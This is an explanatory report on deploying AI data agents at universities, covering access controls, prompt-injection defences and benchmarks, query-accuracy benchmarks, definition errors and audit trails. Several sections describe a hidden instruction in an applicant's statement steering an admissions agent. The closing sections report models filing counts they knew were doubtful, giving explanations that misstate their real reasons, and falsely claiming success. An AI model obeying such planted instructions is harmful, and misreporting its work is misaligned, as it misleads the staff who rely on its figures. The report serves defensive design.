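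A shared service account has the same access to data whoever is using it, so the application layer has to apply each user's own limits. At UC San Diego, a model turns the user's question into SQL, and the system then checks the user's permissions and retrieves only authorised data, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Ushering in a New Era of AI-Driven Data Insights* (2025).

The University of St. Thomas in Minnesota limits an agent to one area of data. The university keeps its data in a central store, divides responsibility for the data among the areas that use it, and tags it so that software can recognise where it belongs. Jena Zangs, the chief data and AI officer, explains in the university's *In the News* that this keeps an agent in a specific domain, so it doesn't need access to the entire database. A fault in a housing agent would then expose no payroll records. The student-success agent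 described earlier would lose much of this protection because it needs data from several domains.

Within a domain, a university can restrict access to rows and columns. With a row restriction, the database adds a condition to every query. If an adviser's agent queries the grades of all students, the database returns only her advisees' grades. This works without any instruction to the model. A column restriction removes a field, such as home address or accommodation codes, from every row returned.

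A limit on how many rows a query can return reduces the damage if the query is too broad. With a limit of 500 rows, one mistaken query can't return the records of all 20,000 students. The limit should apply to the rows a query returns, not the rows it reads, because calculating a retention rate may require reading every student's row but returns a single number. An agent could still retrieve all 20,000 records by sending 40 queries for 500 rows each, so the university also needs a limit for the whole task.

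This kind of limit can cause a silent error. If the database returns the first 500 rows without indicating that there are more, an agent may average them and present the result as the university-wide average. The system should return an error instead of a partial result, so that the agent has to request a total or a narrower group.

### Tools that change records

Some agents need to change records as well as read them. The safest arrangement is to leave the reading tools as they are and add a separate tool, with its own login, for each permitted change. Suppose a university wants an agent to clear library holds for students who have returned their books. A tool that runs any SQL command could clear every hold and change grades too. A narrower tool takes a student number and removes the hold only after confirming that the library placed it and that the book is back, so a mistaken call can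 clear one hold at most.

Staff can test an agent's tools on a copy of the system before the agent uses them on live records. A copy made from real student records needs the same protection as the originals, so invented records are better for most tests. Staff also have to disconnect the copy from email and payments, or a test of a financial aid agent could send award letters to real students.

When an agent changes a live record, the tool can save the old value and a label for the agent's run. If an agent clears 300 holds by mistake, staff can find that run and restore all the holds. But restoring a hold does not remove a student from a course she joined in the meantime.

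### Instructions hidden in an application

Suppose an admissions agent summarises the documents that applicants upload. One personal statement contains an instruction, invisible to human readers, for AI systems to recommend the applicant. This is another case of prompt injection. If the agent can also open other applicants' files and send email, the instruction could instead be to email those files to a stranger.

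*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to fix. In SQL injection, a database wrongly runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the text separately as data, which the database will never execute. A language model, however, receives the university's instructions and the applicant's words as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and he advises designers to limit the harm it can do.

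Prompt injection defeats any safeguard that depends on the user's good intent. The admissions officer in this case is honest, trained and entitled to open every application, but the agent uses her access to follow an instruction that an applicant has hidden in one of them. This is an example of the confused deputy problem. The University of Vermont warns staff that PDFs and web pages can contain hidden instructions. This helps people who can choose what to download, but an admissions officer has to process every application and can't see the hidden instruction.

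David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading an application should be able to do only what the university would let the applicant do, which doesn't include opening other people's files.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same applies to text inside the university's own databases. A comments field, for example, may contain text that a student typed. A retention query that returns only counts can pass on almost none of this text, and a column restriction can keep the comments out.

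### Designs that contain prompt injection

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They propose six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, and each limits the agent's flexibility. The table adapts three of them to campus work.

| Design | Campus example | What it gives up |
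|---|---|---|
| The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | An applicant's question leads to one of ten prepared status checks | Any request that nobody prepared for |
| The agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted | "Read today's calendar, then email it to the adviser" | The ability to change course after reading |
| A separate model with no tools reads the untrusted text and returns only fixed fields | One model per application reports which documents are missing | Details that do not fit the fields |

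Even with a fixed plan, text in the calendar can change the contents of the adviser's email, though it can't add a new recipient.

The separate reader suits applications best. In a similar example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which involves job applications, a separate model reads each CV and fills in set fields, such as years of experience, and the rest of the system works from those fields. An applicant can still inflate his own score with a hidden instruction, as he could by lying, but his document can't lower anyone else's score. The protection weakens if the reader may return a free-text summary, because the summary can pass the hidden instruction to the rest of the system.

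A university can also limit where an agent sends data. An admissions agent that can write only to the officer who started it cannot send files to a stranger. The limit has to cover web requests and shared folders as well as email.

Some agents need to write to outsiders, and for them the software can track where information came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes software that labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. Anything the agent produces from labelled data inherits the stricter label. The software checks the labels before each action. For example, it could block an email to an outsider if the email was influenced by an applicant's text and contains another student's record. The same agent could still send a public list of deadlines.

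### How well they work and what they cost

Palumbo and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They tested each defence five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. Every set-up in the table also repeated the user's request to the model after each tool result.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
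|---|---:|---:|
| Repeating the request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the tools the task needs, and the rest are off | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Enforced rules on where each action and its details came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| Enforced rules against consequential actions after untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strictest rules stopped nearly every attack, but the agent then failed two-thirds of its ordinary work. The rules in the third row were almost as safe, and the agent completed nearly twice as much work under them. AgentDojo also counted some attacks as successful even though the monitor had blocked the harmful call. Without those, the attack success rates in the last two rows fall to 0.2 and 0.3 percent. The remaining successful attacks put false text in the agent's final answer, which the monitor did not check, and this is a serious gap for agents that write reports.

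In Costa and colleagues' own test, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded once the software enforced their rules. Completion of messaging tasks fell from 93 to 48 percent, and of office tasks from 75 to 59 percent. Some of this loss was intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are designed to block. Replacing GPT-4o with a better model, OpenAI's o1, recovered part of the rest, raising completion of travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

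Barriers interfere much less with an agent's work when they enforce ordinary office rules. Palumbo and colleagues gave customer-service agents written policies on refunds and bookings, then added a monitor that enforced the same policies. The average success rate across three models rose from 75 to 82 percent on airline tasks and from 86 to 87 percent on retail tasks. When the monitor blocked an action that broke a rule, the agent received the reason and could correct itself. A rule that an agent may clear only library holds is similar, so enforcing it should interfere little with the agent's work.

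Later results are mixed. *APPA* (July 2026) gives a blocked agent an approved way to continue. Agents using it completed 64 to 91 percent of tasks, depending on the test, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. *INFUSE* (October 2026) tested two existing controls on agents that work through a command line, and neither clearly reduced attacks. One of them cut completed work by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models measured. Those results apply to the researchers' own adaptations of the controls, but a command line can run almost any program, so it is hard to write a rule that allows useful commands and blocks harmful ones. A university can write such rules more easily if its agents use narrow tools.

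The benchmarks may also overstate how well the defences work. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, note that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, and that the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the defence. A degree-check agent that finds an unexpected transfer credit would need a new plan, so fixed plans could fail more often on campus than in the test. Xiang and colleagues accept that a model may have to judge whether a change of plan is safe, but they want that model to receive only a short, structured description of the change and never the untrusted text. They would have the agent ask the user when the user's wishes are unclear.

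Models have become much harder to mislead. According to the news site VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded 57 percent of the time within 200 attempts when the model controlled a graphical screen with safeguards on. Every attempt against the same model failed in a restricted coding environment. By July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for the previous model.

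These tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the improvement is real and reduces usefulness only slightly. It makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't limit the damage if one does. If 50 applicants each made 15 attempts as skilled as those in the test, a 2 percent success rate would mean that about one applicant succeeded. The result would be an undeserved recommendation if the agent could reach only that applicant's own file, but it could be a breach affecting every applicant if the agent had access to all the files and to email.

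### When staff go around the barriers

Strict technical barriers can leave records less protected if they lead staff to use tools without such barriers. Suppose a budget analyst needs figures by four o'clock, and the approved agent refuses her query because the result is too large. She exports a spreadsheet and uploads it to her personal chatbot account. The university then has no contract covering the data and no log of what happened to it.

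A ban alone does not stop staff from uploading non-public data to an AI tool. Rowan University's *Rowan adopts new AI policy* (2024) allows only public data in tools the university hasn't approved. This is an instruction to staff rather than a technical control, since the upload still works if someone ignores it.

The usual answer is to make the approved route easier to use than the alternatives. Wharton calls this a "virtuous path", a supported set-up that meets the needs that lead people to use agents. It argues that even a trained user can't judge which controls are adequate across several systems, so the university has to mark the acceptable routes clearly. Rowan's staff asked why they couldn't just download the data into Excel or keep their old reports. Vijayakumar and Alapati concluded that people adopt a tool more readily when it works inside the systems they already use.

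Clear limits also help. Rowan's course chatbot at first offered only a blank box, and users asked it which professors give good grades. The team added sample questions and a list of the chatbot's data sources, and the chatbot now explains why a question is out of scope and where to find the answer. The analyst's agent could likewise offer a summary by department, or a form for requesting the full file, with a reply from someone the same day.

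The weakness in this reply is that a tool that never refuses a request will sometimes be easier to use, whatever the university does. Neither Wharton nor Rowan reports how many staff have returned to an approved tool. A university therefore also needs limits on bulk exports and someone to review refused requests regularly. If a rule mostly blocks legitimate work, it is too strict.

The risk of workarounds doesn't justify removing the barriers from the approved agent. An analyst who works around them can upload only the records she can export, but an agent with an unrestricted service account could expose every record to anyone who can get it to read their text.

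## When a number from an agent is correct

An agent can stay within every technical restriction and still report a wrong figure. When Rowan University's data team gave an early version of its tool the prompt "Show me enrollment", the tool replied that the university had enrolled 600,000 students. The team explains in EDUCAUSE Review that the tool had added up the enrolment counts for every academic year on file. The addition was correct and the database returned no error.

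### Four conditions

A figure from an agent is correct only if it meets four conditions:

- The query runs, so the database returns a result rather than an error message.
- The calculation matches the agent's description of it. If the agent calls the figure a number of students, the query counts each student once.
- The figure follows the institution's definition of every term in it.
- The figure answers the question that the person asked.

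If the query fails to run, the agent can try again. If any of the other conditions is not met, the agent returns a wrong result that looks normal, which is called a silent error.

Calculation errors often come from joins. Suppose a university has 1,100 international students, and 80 of them have a second major. If the agent joins the table of students to a table of majors and counts the rows, it counts those 80 students twice and gets 1,180, a wrong total that looks plausible.

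Rowan's figure of 600,000 was a definition error. The university counts enrolment each term, using the students on its books at the census date, but the tool didn't have that rule. The word "freshmen" caused similar trouble. Some Rowan offices classify freshmen by credits earned, while others use the word for students admitted to college for the first time. The registrar may mean the group that arrives in autumn. A student who brings 30 credits from high school is a freshman to the admissions office but may be a sophomore by credits. Each definition is valid for its own purpose, so the tool can't determine the right one from the data alone.

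Rowan's team found more terms like this. "Enrollment by year" could refer to the calendar, academic or fiscal year, and the tool picked one at random. A request for "average aid per student" produced an inflated figure because the tool combined grants, loans and work-study. The team then wrote separate definitions for aid awarded, aid accepted and aid disbursed, which also improved reports that didn't involve AI.

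Different people can check different conditions. The database shows whether a query runs, and an analyst who reads the query can find a duplicated row. A data steward, the official responsible for a set of data and its definitions, can confirm what "freshmen" means. Often only the person who asked can tell whether the figure answers the question.

A query can meet all four conditions and still repeat a mistake in the records. Rowan's course chatbot once found no prerequisites for some courses because a department had typed them into a comments field and left the proper column empty.

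### How many international students in ten years?

A dean can ask Carnegie Mellon's pilot tool this question, which has many defensible answers even though it sounds precise. Here are some for an invented university.

On each autumn census date from 2017 to 2026, the university had between 900 and 1,250 students on student visas. The ten headcounts add up to 10,750. Two queries that differ by one word and a column name give very different results:

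```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM autumn_census
WHERE visa IN ('F-1', 'J-1') AND year BETWEEN 2017 AND 2026;
Result: 10,750

SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT student_id) FROM autumn_census
WHERE visa IN ('F-1', 'J-1') AND year BETWEEN 2017 AND 2026;
Result: 4,300
```

The first query counts a student again every autumn, while the second counts each student only once. The average student was enrolled for two and a half autumns, so the first query's total of 10,750 is 2.5 times the second's total of 4,300.

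The count also depends on which census dates are used. Another 350 students came only for a spring term, so they appear in a spring census but not in an autumn one. A further 150 registered and left before any census date, so official counts exclude them, even though the university may have taught them for a week.

Visa status is harder because it changes. Of the 4,300 people, 240 have since become permanent residents or citizens. If the agent takes visa status from the current student table, which keeps only the latest value, it will leave those 240 out of past counts too. The census table avoids this because it stores each student's status on census day. Some offices also use "international" for anyone who is not a US citizen, which would add 1,160 people who never held a student visa.

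Full-time equivalent (FTE) measures the amount of study rather than the number of people. One common rule counts each part-time student as a third of a full-time one. In autumn 2026 the university had 1,010 full-time and 90 part-time students on student visas, so their FTE was 1,010 + 90 ÷ 3 = 1,040.

| What the agent counts | Answer |
|---|---:|
| FTE in autumn 2026 | 1,040 |
| Average autumn headcount | 1,075 |
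| Headcount in autumn 2026 | 1,100 |
| People at any autumn census, by today's visa status | 4,060 |
| People at any autumn census, by visa status at the time | 4,300 |
| People at any autumn or spring census | 4,650 |
| People who registered for any term, even briefly | 4,800 |
| All non-citizens at any autumn census | 5,460 |
| Autumn headcounts added together | 10,750 |
| Autumn and spring headcounts added together | 21,000 |

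If the dean is writing a speech about how many people have come from abroad, either 4,300 or 4,650 would suit her. To decide how many advisers to hire, she needs the headcount for each year, and to plan teaching she may need FTE. The 21,000 is almost useless to her, although an agent could present it as confidently as any of the others.

A reply can state the definition the agent used: "4,300 different people held a student visa on at least one autumn census date from 2017 to 2026." The dean can then object if she meant something else. The agent could also ask her what she means before it runs anything. Rowan's team wants its tool to do that, but reports that the tool still tends to make an assumption and carry on.

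### Queries that run and return the wrong answer

Error messages catch only a small share of wrong answers. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) tested eight models on questions about MongoDB databases, which use a different query language from SQL. About 98.5 percent of the queries written by Anthropic's Claude models ran without an error. The most accurate Claude model, Opus 4.5, answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, or 70 percent when given background knowledge about the data. Even with that help, more than a quarter of its queries ran and returned a wrong answer.

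*ESQ-Bench* (2026) used Oracle databases, the kind that holds most of Rowan's data. In the third of its three tiers of questions, 80 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's queries ran, and about 69 percent of those returned the right result. An agent that retries until a query runs would remove the queries that fail to run, but not those that run and return a wrong result.

### A test on a university's own warehouse

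*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant benchmark for universities because one of its three data warehouses belongs to an academic institution. That warehouse has 97 tables and 1,530 columns on courses, students, staff, libraries, buildings and rooms. The other two belong to a research laboratory's computing team and a residential facility. *BEAVER* uses real queries from these organisations' logs and reports, each paired with a plain-English question that database administrators helped to write.

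One question is partly about rooms in the "Stata building". The table of rooms has no building names, so the agent has to find another table that gives the building's key, 32. To match rooms with courses, it must work out that the column FCLT_ROOM_KEY in one table corresponds to MEET_PLACE in another. Nothing in the database declares this link. The correct query is more than 100 lines long.

The best-performing method was ReFoRCE, in which an agent explores the columns, writes several candidate queries and takes a majority vote. It answered 10.8 percent of BEAVER's questions correctly with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 11.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues then gave the systems expert hints, including the right tables, the columns that link them and facts such as the building key. The best score with GPT-5.2 rose to 30.1 percent.

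These overall scores hide a large difference between simple and complex questions. The current version has 9,128 questions, but only 254 come directly from the organisations. A language model drafted the rest from patterns in the real queries, and experts checked them. Averaged over seven models, ReFoRCE had these results:

| Type of question | Correct |
|---|---:|
| Simple in structure, but requires local knowledge | 32.0% |
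| Complex, without local knowledge | 7.2% |
| Complex, and requires local knowledge | 5.4% |
| Real questions from logs and reports | 8.2% |

A dean's request for a headcount is most like the simple questions, so 10.8 percent underestimates an agent's accuracy on it. But even 32 percent accuracy is far too low for an official figure.

Many of the remaining mistakes would be hard to notice in a report. Even with hints, some systems counted rows when they should have added up an enrolment column. For 40 courses with 25 students each, they would report 40 enrolments instead of 1,000. The result could look reasonable if the data had a single row for each large lecture and several for each seminar. Other systems left out a filter for buildings the institution owns, so they included every building.

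*Beyond the Harness* (Gwimm and Eisenach, 2026) gives the clearest score for the academic warehouse alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a single query for each of 300 of the warehouse's questions, without being able to explore the database, and answered 19 correctly (6.3 percent). When it was also given past queries and reference cards summarising how each table is normally used, it answered 27 correctly (9 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. The cards seemed to help more on an online retailer's own queries, where they could draw on a rich history of use, but only 102 of those queries could be used to test actual results.

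These models are now old. *NIFT-SQL* (November 2026) still cites the 10.8 percent for GPT-5.2 as the best BEAVER result, so the benchmark doesn't show how well newer models would do. BEAVER also gives the model a large warehouse with cryptic names and no semantic layer, which a careful university would avoid.

### Agents that explore, calculate and report

More recent tests give agents more freedom. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents the Data Agent Benchmark (DAB), first released in March 2026. Each of its 104 questions requires data from at least two databases, and agents can write programs as well as queries. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave each agent five attempts per question. The best agent was right in 57 percent of attempts.

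Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies that were building data agents, then reproduced the problems the companies described by giving the same item different identifiers in different databases, moving values from columns into free text, and writing some amounts as "1.5M" and others in words. Similar problems exist on campuses, where the housing office may write a student number with leading zeros and the library without. In the study, about 90 percent of the agents' wrong answers came from a bad plan or a faulty program rather than from choosing the wrong data.

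DAB's marking is lenient in a way that matters for reports, because a response that contains the correct answer passes even if it also contains false statements.

Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) test still longer tasks in *Argo-Bench*. They work for TextQL, which makes data agents. They simulated a food delivery business in New York City and stored its records in 235 tables modelled on Oracle's business software. Because they built the simulation, they know facts that the agent has to reconstruct, such as which couriers stole orders. The 210 tasks include reports as well as actions such as banning accounts, allocating bonuses and publishing the data behind a dashboard.

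Of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving 34.8 percent of the tasks, where "solving" means scoring at least 95 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra solved 27.6 percent. Their average scores varied widely by type of work:

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finance | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Dashboards | 84.6 | 71.0 |
| Compliance | 81.6 | 85.7 |
| Fraud | 66.1 | 48.0 |
| Forecasts | 35.3 | 39.5 |

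The best models do much better than the headline result suggests on finance figures and dashboards, the tasks closest to routine campus reporting. Universities should be more careful with forecasts, because across all the models, the ranges meant to contain the true value 80 percent of the time did so only 45 percent of the time. A budget office that relied on such a range for next year's enrolment would plan for too little uncertainty.

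In many failures, the agent applied a sound method to the wrong quantity. In one task, agents had to report the results of a discount campaign separately for members and non-members. Members whose card was declined lost their benefits after seven days, but their contracts stayed on file for weeks. In 24 failed runs, the agents used the contract dates to decide who was a member. In seven of those runs, every other figure was right to within a few dollars. In the three successful runs, the agents worked out who was a member from the billing history and checked the result against orders on which members had received a benefit. The same problem arises when a student has stopped attending but the registrar hasn't processed the withdrawal.

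In another task, 46 of 47 completed runs gave wrong counts because the warehouse stored only half of the location reports that the couriers' app had sent. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its notes that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, but it filed the count anyway. Across all the dashboard tasks, two-thirds of the tables that had the correct structure scored zero for their values.

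In a group of tasks about cutting courier bonuses, the average score rose from 18.5 to 61.7 when the prompt explained what the bonuses were for and mentioned a useful comparison group. A dean may likewise get a better answer by stating the purpose of a request, such as "I need this to decide how many advisers to hire."

In a report, an error in one result can also spread to others that depend on it. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sets of related questions to answer in one report, 58 questions in all. Most of the researchers work for the database company Snowflake. The best set-up scored 0.82 out of 1. In the four set-ups the researchers examined closely, misread requirements accounted for 51.5 percent of the lost points, and questions that failed because the agent reused a result from another question accounted for 29 percent.

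If an agent wrongly includes transfer students in the group of new students for the engineering dean's retention report, it will use that group for every department's rate, the comparison with last year and the written explanation. The parts will agree with one another, so a reader who checks the report for consistency will find nothing wrong.

### Why a score of 96.7 percent is compatible with these results

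The best system on another benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow, now scores 96.7 percent, up from 23.8 percent when the benchmark came out. Agents do much worse on BEAVER. Chen and colleagues report that ReFoRCE scored 11.4 percent on BEAVER with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had scored 62.9 percent on Spider 2.0, so the material makes a large difference.

Tomitsuka and colleagues explain that two-thirds of Spider 2.0-Snow's 547 questions use public datasets from Google's BigQuery service, and another quarter use sample databases. Tutorials and textbooks describe many of these, so a model may know their structure from its training, but no public text explains a university's private status codes. The benchmark also requires only a query, whereas Argo-Bench's agents have to forecast, choose and act.

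Errors in the benchmarks' answer keys are a more serious problem. An audit by Jin and colleagues, cited by both Tomitsuka and colleagues and Ma and colleagues, found errors in 62.8 percent of the answer queries released for Spider 2.0-Snow and 52.8 percent of those in a small version of BIRD, another widely used benchmark. Most often, the people who wrote the answers had misread the data or the database's structure.

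A benchmark score measures agreement with the answer key. If 62.8 percent of the whole key were wrong, a system that agreed with 96.7 percent of it would have to agree with many wrong answers. The smallest possible overlap is:

```
96.7 + 62.8 − 100 = 59.5 percent of all questions
```

The real overlap may be smaller, because the audit covered only the released queries, a faulty query can return the right result, and the benchmark's maintainers may have corrected some answers. Still, the calculation shows that a near-perfect score on a faulty answer key is not evidence of near-perfect accuracy. A system can reach that score by learning the habits of the people who wrote the key.

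Errors in an answer key can also lower a good system's score, because some of its correct answers are marked wrong. When the auditors corrected BIRD's errors, some agents moved up to nine places in the ranking. Small differences between systems on such tests are therefore very weak evidence that one is better than another.

BEAVER may have this problem too. Its annotators agreed with one another about 83 percent of the time, and an early release included questions whose official answer was empty. Some questions have more than one good answer. In *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL*, Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi (2026) had a language model compare their system's queries on BEAVER with the official ones. On open-ended questions, it gave the system's queries a slightly higher average score (9.00 against 8.85 out of 10) but picked the official query in 61 percent of direct comparisons.

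However, faulty or narrow answer keys probably don't account for most of BEAVER's low scores. On the 114 questions with a clear answer, the same judge preferred the official query 65 percent of the time and the system's query 26 percent of the time. The system used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 95.7 percent of its queries ran.

Argo-Bench takes its answer key from the simulation, which avoids human mistakes, but the simulation contains its designers' assumptions. Tomitsuka and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark compares agents and does not estimate how well they would do on a real company's data.

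### Supplying definitions and enforcing them

Giving an agent the definitions does not, on its own, reliably prevent definition errors. *EntSQL* (2026) gave agents long business documents that explained the relevant terms and rules, and the best average accuracy was 15.9 percent. An agent has to find the right passage, understand it and apply it in the query, and it can fail at each step.

*AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2027), written for a conference, tested how much it matters whether software enforces the definitions. The test used 606 requests about two public data sources, the World Bank's development indicators and US air-quality measurements. An agent should have answered 456 of the requests and asked the user to clarify another 58 that were too vague. The data could not support an answer to the other 92.

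Both versions of the agent had the same definitions and the same database. In one version, the model simply received the definitions as text and wrote a query. In the other, called AgentOnto, the definitions controlled each step:

1. The model writes a plan that refers to defined items, such as a named measure, rather than to database columns.
2. The software checks that every item exists, that the plan follows the rules for its use, and that the database has the data for it.
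3. If the plan passes, the software translates it into a query and runs it.
4. If information is missing or the data can't support the request, the agent asks for clarification or declines.

When the model had the definitions only as text, an average of 50.9 percent of the answers it returned across the two data sources were silently wrong. When the definitions were enforced, the average was 5.5 percent. The model handled 51.4 percent of requests correctly without enforcement and 95.9 percent with it, counting requests it correctly declined.

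In the dean's case, the definition of headcount could include a rule against adding it up across terms. An agent that plans to add ten autumn headcounts together would then fail the check, and the dean would not receive the figure of 10,750. The agent could instead offer the number of different people or the yearly figures.

Part of AgentOnto's improvement came from declining more requests. In Pan and colleagues' test, four existing methods answered at least 92 percent of requests, although only about 75 percent should have been answered. Between 44 and 57 percent of their answers were wrong. AgentOnto answered 76 percent, which was about right for this test, though staff may find it annoying when an agent declines a quarter of their requests.

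The result depends on good definitions. The 95.9 percent was measured with a fixed set of definitions that the researchers supplied to both versions. When AgentOnto had to build its own from documents, examples and the database, and then refine them, accuracy fell to 87.5 percent. A university that hasn't settled what "freshmen" means would have no definition to enforce. Enforcing a bad definition would produce the same wrong answer every time.

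The answer key came from a language model in the same family as the one that ran the agents, with a separate check by a model, so some answers may be wrong in ways that favour these agents. But both versions were scored against the same key, so a fault in it is unlikely to explain a drop from 51 to 5.5 percent. Half of the authors' affiliations are commercial. Pan and colleagues mention a deployment in higher education with 3,000 students and 36,000 grade records, but the results they report are from a manufacturer.

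Enforcement does not stop an agent from returning a valid figure for the wrong question. If the dean needs headcount and the agent plans an FTE calculation, the plan passes the check because every item in it is properly defined. Rowan University reduces this risk by offering separate agents for separate kinds of figures. One gives enrolment counts from the official census, and another gives figures the university has reported to the federal government through the Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS). The user chooses the set of definitions by choosing the agent. This works for analysts who know the difference, but a new dean may not realise that her choice of agent determines which definitions are used.

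Separate tools can also report different numbers because they use different filters, and each number can be correct. Rowan's team imagines a dashboard that shows 18,000 students and an advising chatbot that gives 17,500. As vendors add AI to more products, a university would have to put the same definitions into each one, and the team finds that few vendors offer good ways to do this.

### How close the tests are to campus reporting

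Most of the standard benchmarks don't focus on what makes a campus figure official. *GROUND* (2026) points out that Spider and BIRD do not treat approved measures, required filters or a report's level of detail as central parts of the test. The newer benchmarks come closer to testing these things, but in different ways.

| Test | Similar to routine campus reporting | Different from it |
|---|---|---|
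| BEAVER | A real academic warehouse and questions from real logs | Mostly long, complex queries, older models and no semantic layer |
| DAB | Data spread over several systems, with identifiers that don't match | Public data that the researchers damaged on purpose |
| Argo-Bench | Finance figures and dashboards from a large record system | A food delivery business, many fraud and forecasting tasks, and unusually tidy tables |
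| AvalancheBench | Several related questions in one report | Much of the information is in reviews, images and scanned documents |
| AgentOnto | Written definitions, and requests that an agent should decline | Country and air-quality statistics rather than records about people |

Many universities plan to have a current model answer common questions through a small set of governed definitions, but no test in the table measures this. Errors should be much rarer there than on BEAVER because the questions are simpler and the definitions are ready. How much rarer is unknown and will differ between campuses.

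A university can estimate its agent's error rate by testing it on past questions whose answers analysts have verified, including some it should decline. Even if the agent answers 100 typical questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 3 percent, because an agent with that rate would get through 100 questions without a mistake about one time in 20. At 2,000 questions a year, 3 percent is 60 wrong answers. As with the audited benchmarks, the reference answers may also contain mistakes, even if they come from last year's official report.

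### Columbia's class sizes

People also publish wrong figures about universities, sometimes for years. For the *U.S. News* college ranking published in 2021, Columbia University reported that 82.5 percent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, doubted this and counted enrolments in the university's public directory of classes. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), he estimated the true share at 63 to 67 percent. He also argued that the $3.1 billion the university reported for instruction appeared to include the cost of treating patients.

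In September 2022 Columbia acknowledged that it had relied on outdated or incorrect methods. The university's new figure for small classes was 57 percent. Columbia fell from second place in the ranking to 18th.

The arithmetic behind the old figures may have been correct. The accounts do include spending on patients, but it isn't spending on instruction, so counting it would be a definition error like Rowan's. Human review is therefore a weaker standard of comparison than it sounds, and the people who wrote the faulty benchmark answers were mostly trying to be careful too.

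People do have an advantage in spotting absurd results. The university's team points out that any Rowan analyst would have questioned a figure of 600,000 students. But 82.5 percent is plausible, and so is 4,060 international students when the right answer is 4,300. Thaddeus found the mistake by rebuilding the figure from a second source, and the successful agents in Argo-Bench used the same method to find out who was really a member.

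## What an audit trail must record

Michael Thaddeus could check Columbia's class sizes because the university published a directory of its classes. Someone who doubts an agent's figure also needs records to check, including the request, the query and the data the query read. Universities often have some of these records, but in different systems, and staff may call any of them "the log".

### Log, trail, lineage and explanation

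A *log* is a list of events that one system recorded. A data warehouse's log might show that an account called "reporting-agent" ran a query at 10:03, but not who wanted the answer or what happened to it.

An *audit trail* links events from several systems so that a reviewer can reconstruct who authorised an action, what the agent did and which data it used. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines it as a chronological, tamper-evident record that joins technical history to decisions such as approvals and waivers. The paper points out that engineers' tools for tracking models and data often omit who approved a change and why.

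*Data lineage* traces a figure back to its sources. For the engineering dean's retention rate, it would show which census table supplied the column "returned" and when the warehouse copied it. Lineage doesn't record who had permission to see the data, so it can be complete even for a figure that nobody was entitled to see.

The agent's *explanation* is text that the model produces about why it took a step. The University of Vermont wants staff to be able to review both what an agent did and "the reasoning behind it". Systems can record its actions, but its reasoning is much harder to establish.

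### Why an explanation does not prove the cause

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested models' explanations by editing a prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. In one example, the small model Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model picked it in all 30 responses and attributed the choice to the show's fame. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30. An agent could likewise use an enrolment table because it was listed first, but explain that it chose the most reliable one.

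The researchers selected that example, but they also ran a broader test. They gave other models a transcript and asked them to predict how various edits would change the behaviour. Adding the original model's explanation did not improve the predictions unless the researchers had trained the model to explain itself, and even then the results were mixed.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and saving that text helps because it can show influences that the answer leaves out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 such models questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4 percent of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8 percent they appeared in neither, although a keyword search can miss a paraphrase.

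Asking a second model to explain the agent's actions is no safer. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) attached three older language models to a program that adjusted electricity generation. When the program took a wrong action, the models justified it fluently 80 to 95 percent of the time, in 20 tests per model.

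Even an agent's statement that it has finished a task needs checking. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such statements with the state of the system. In some parts of one benchmark, the agent wrongly reported success in 45 to 48 percent of its failures, though in another part it did so in only 3 percent. A mail server's log is therefore better evidence that an agent sent a report than the agent's own message.

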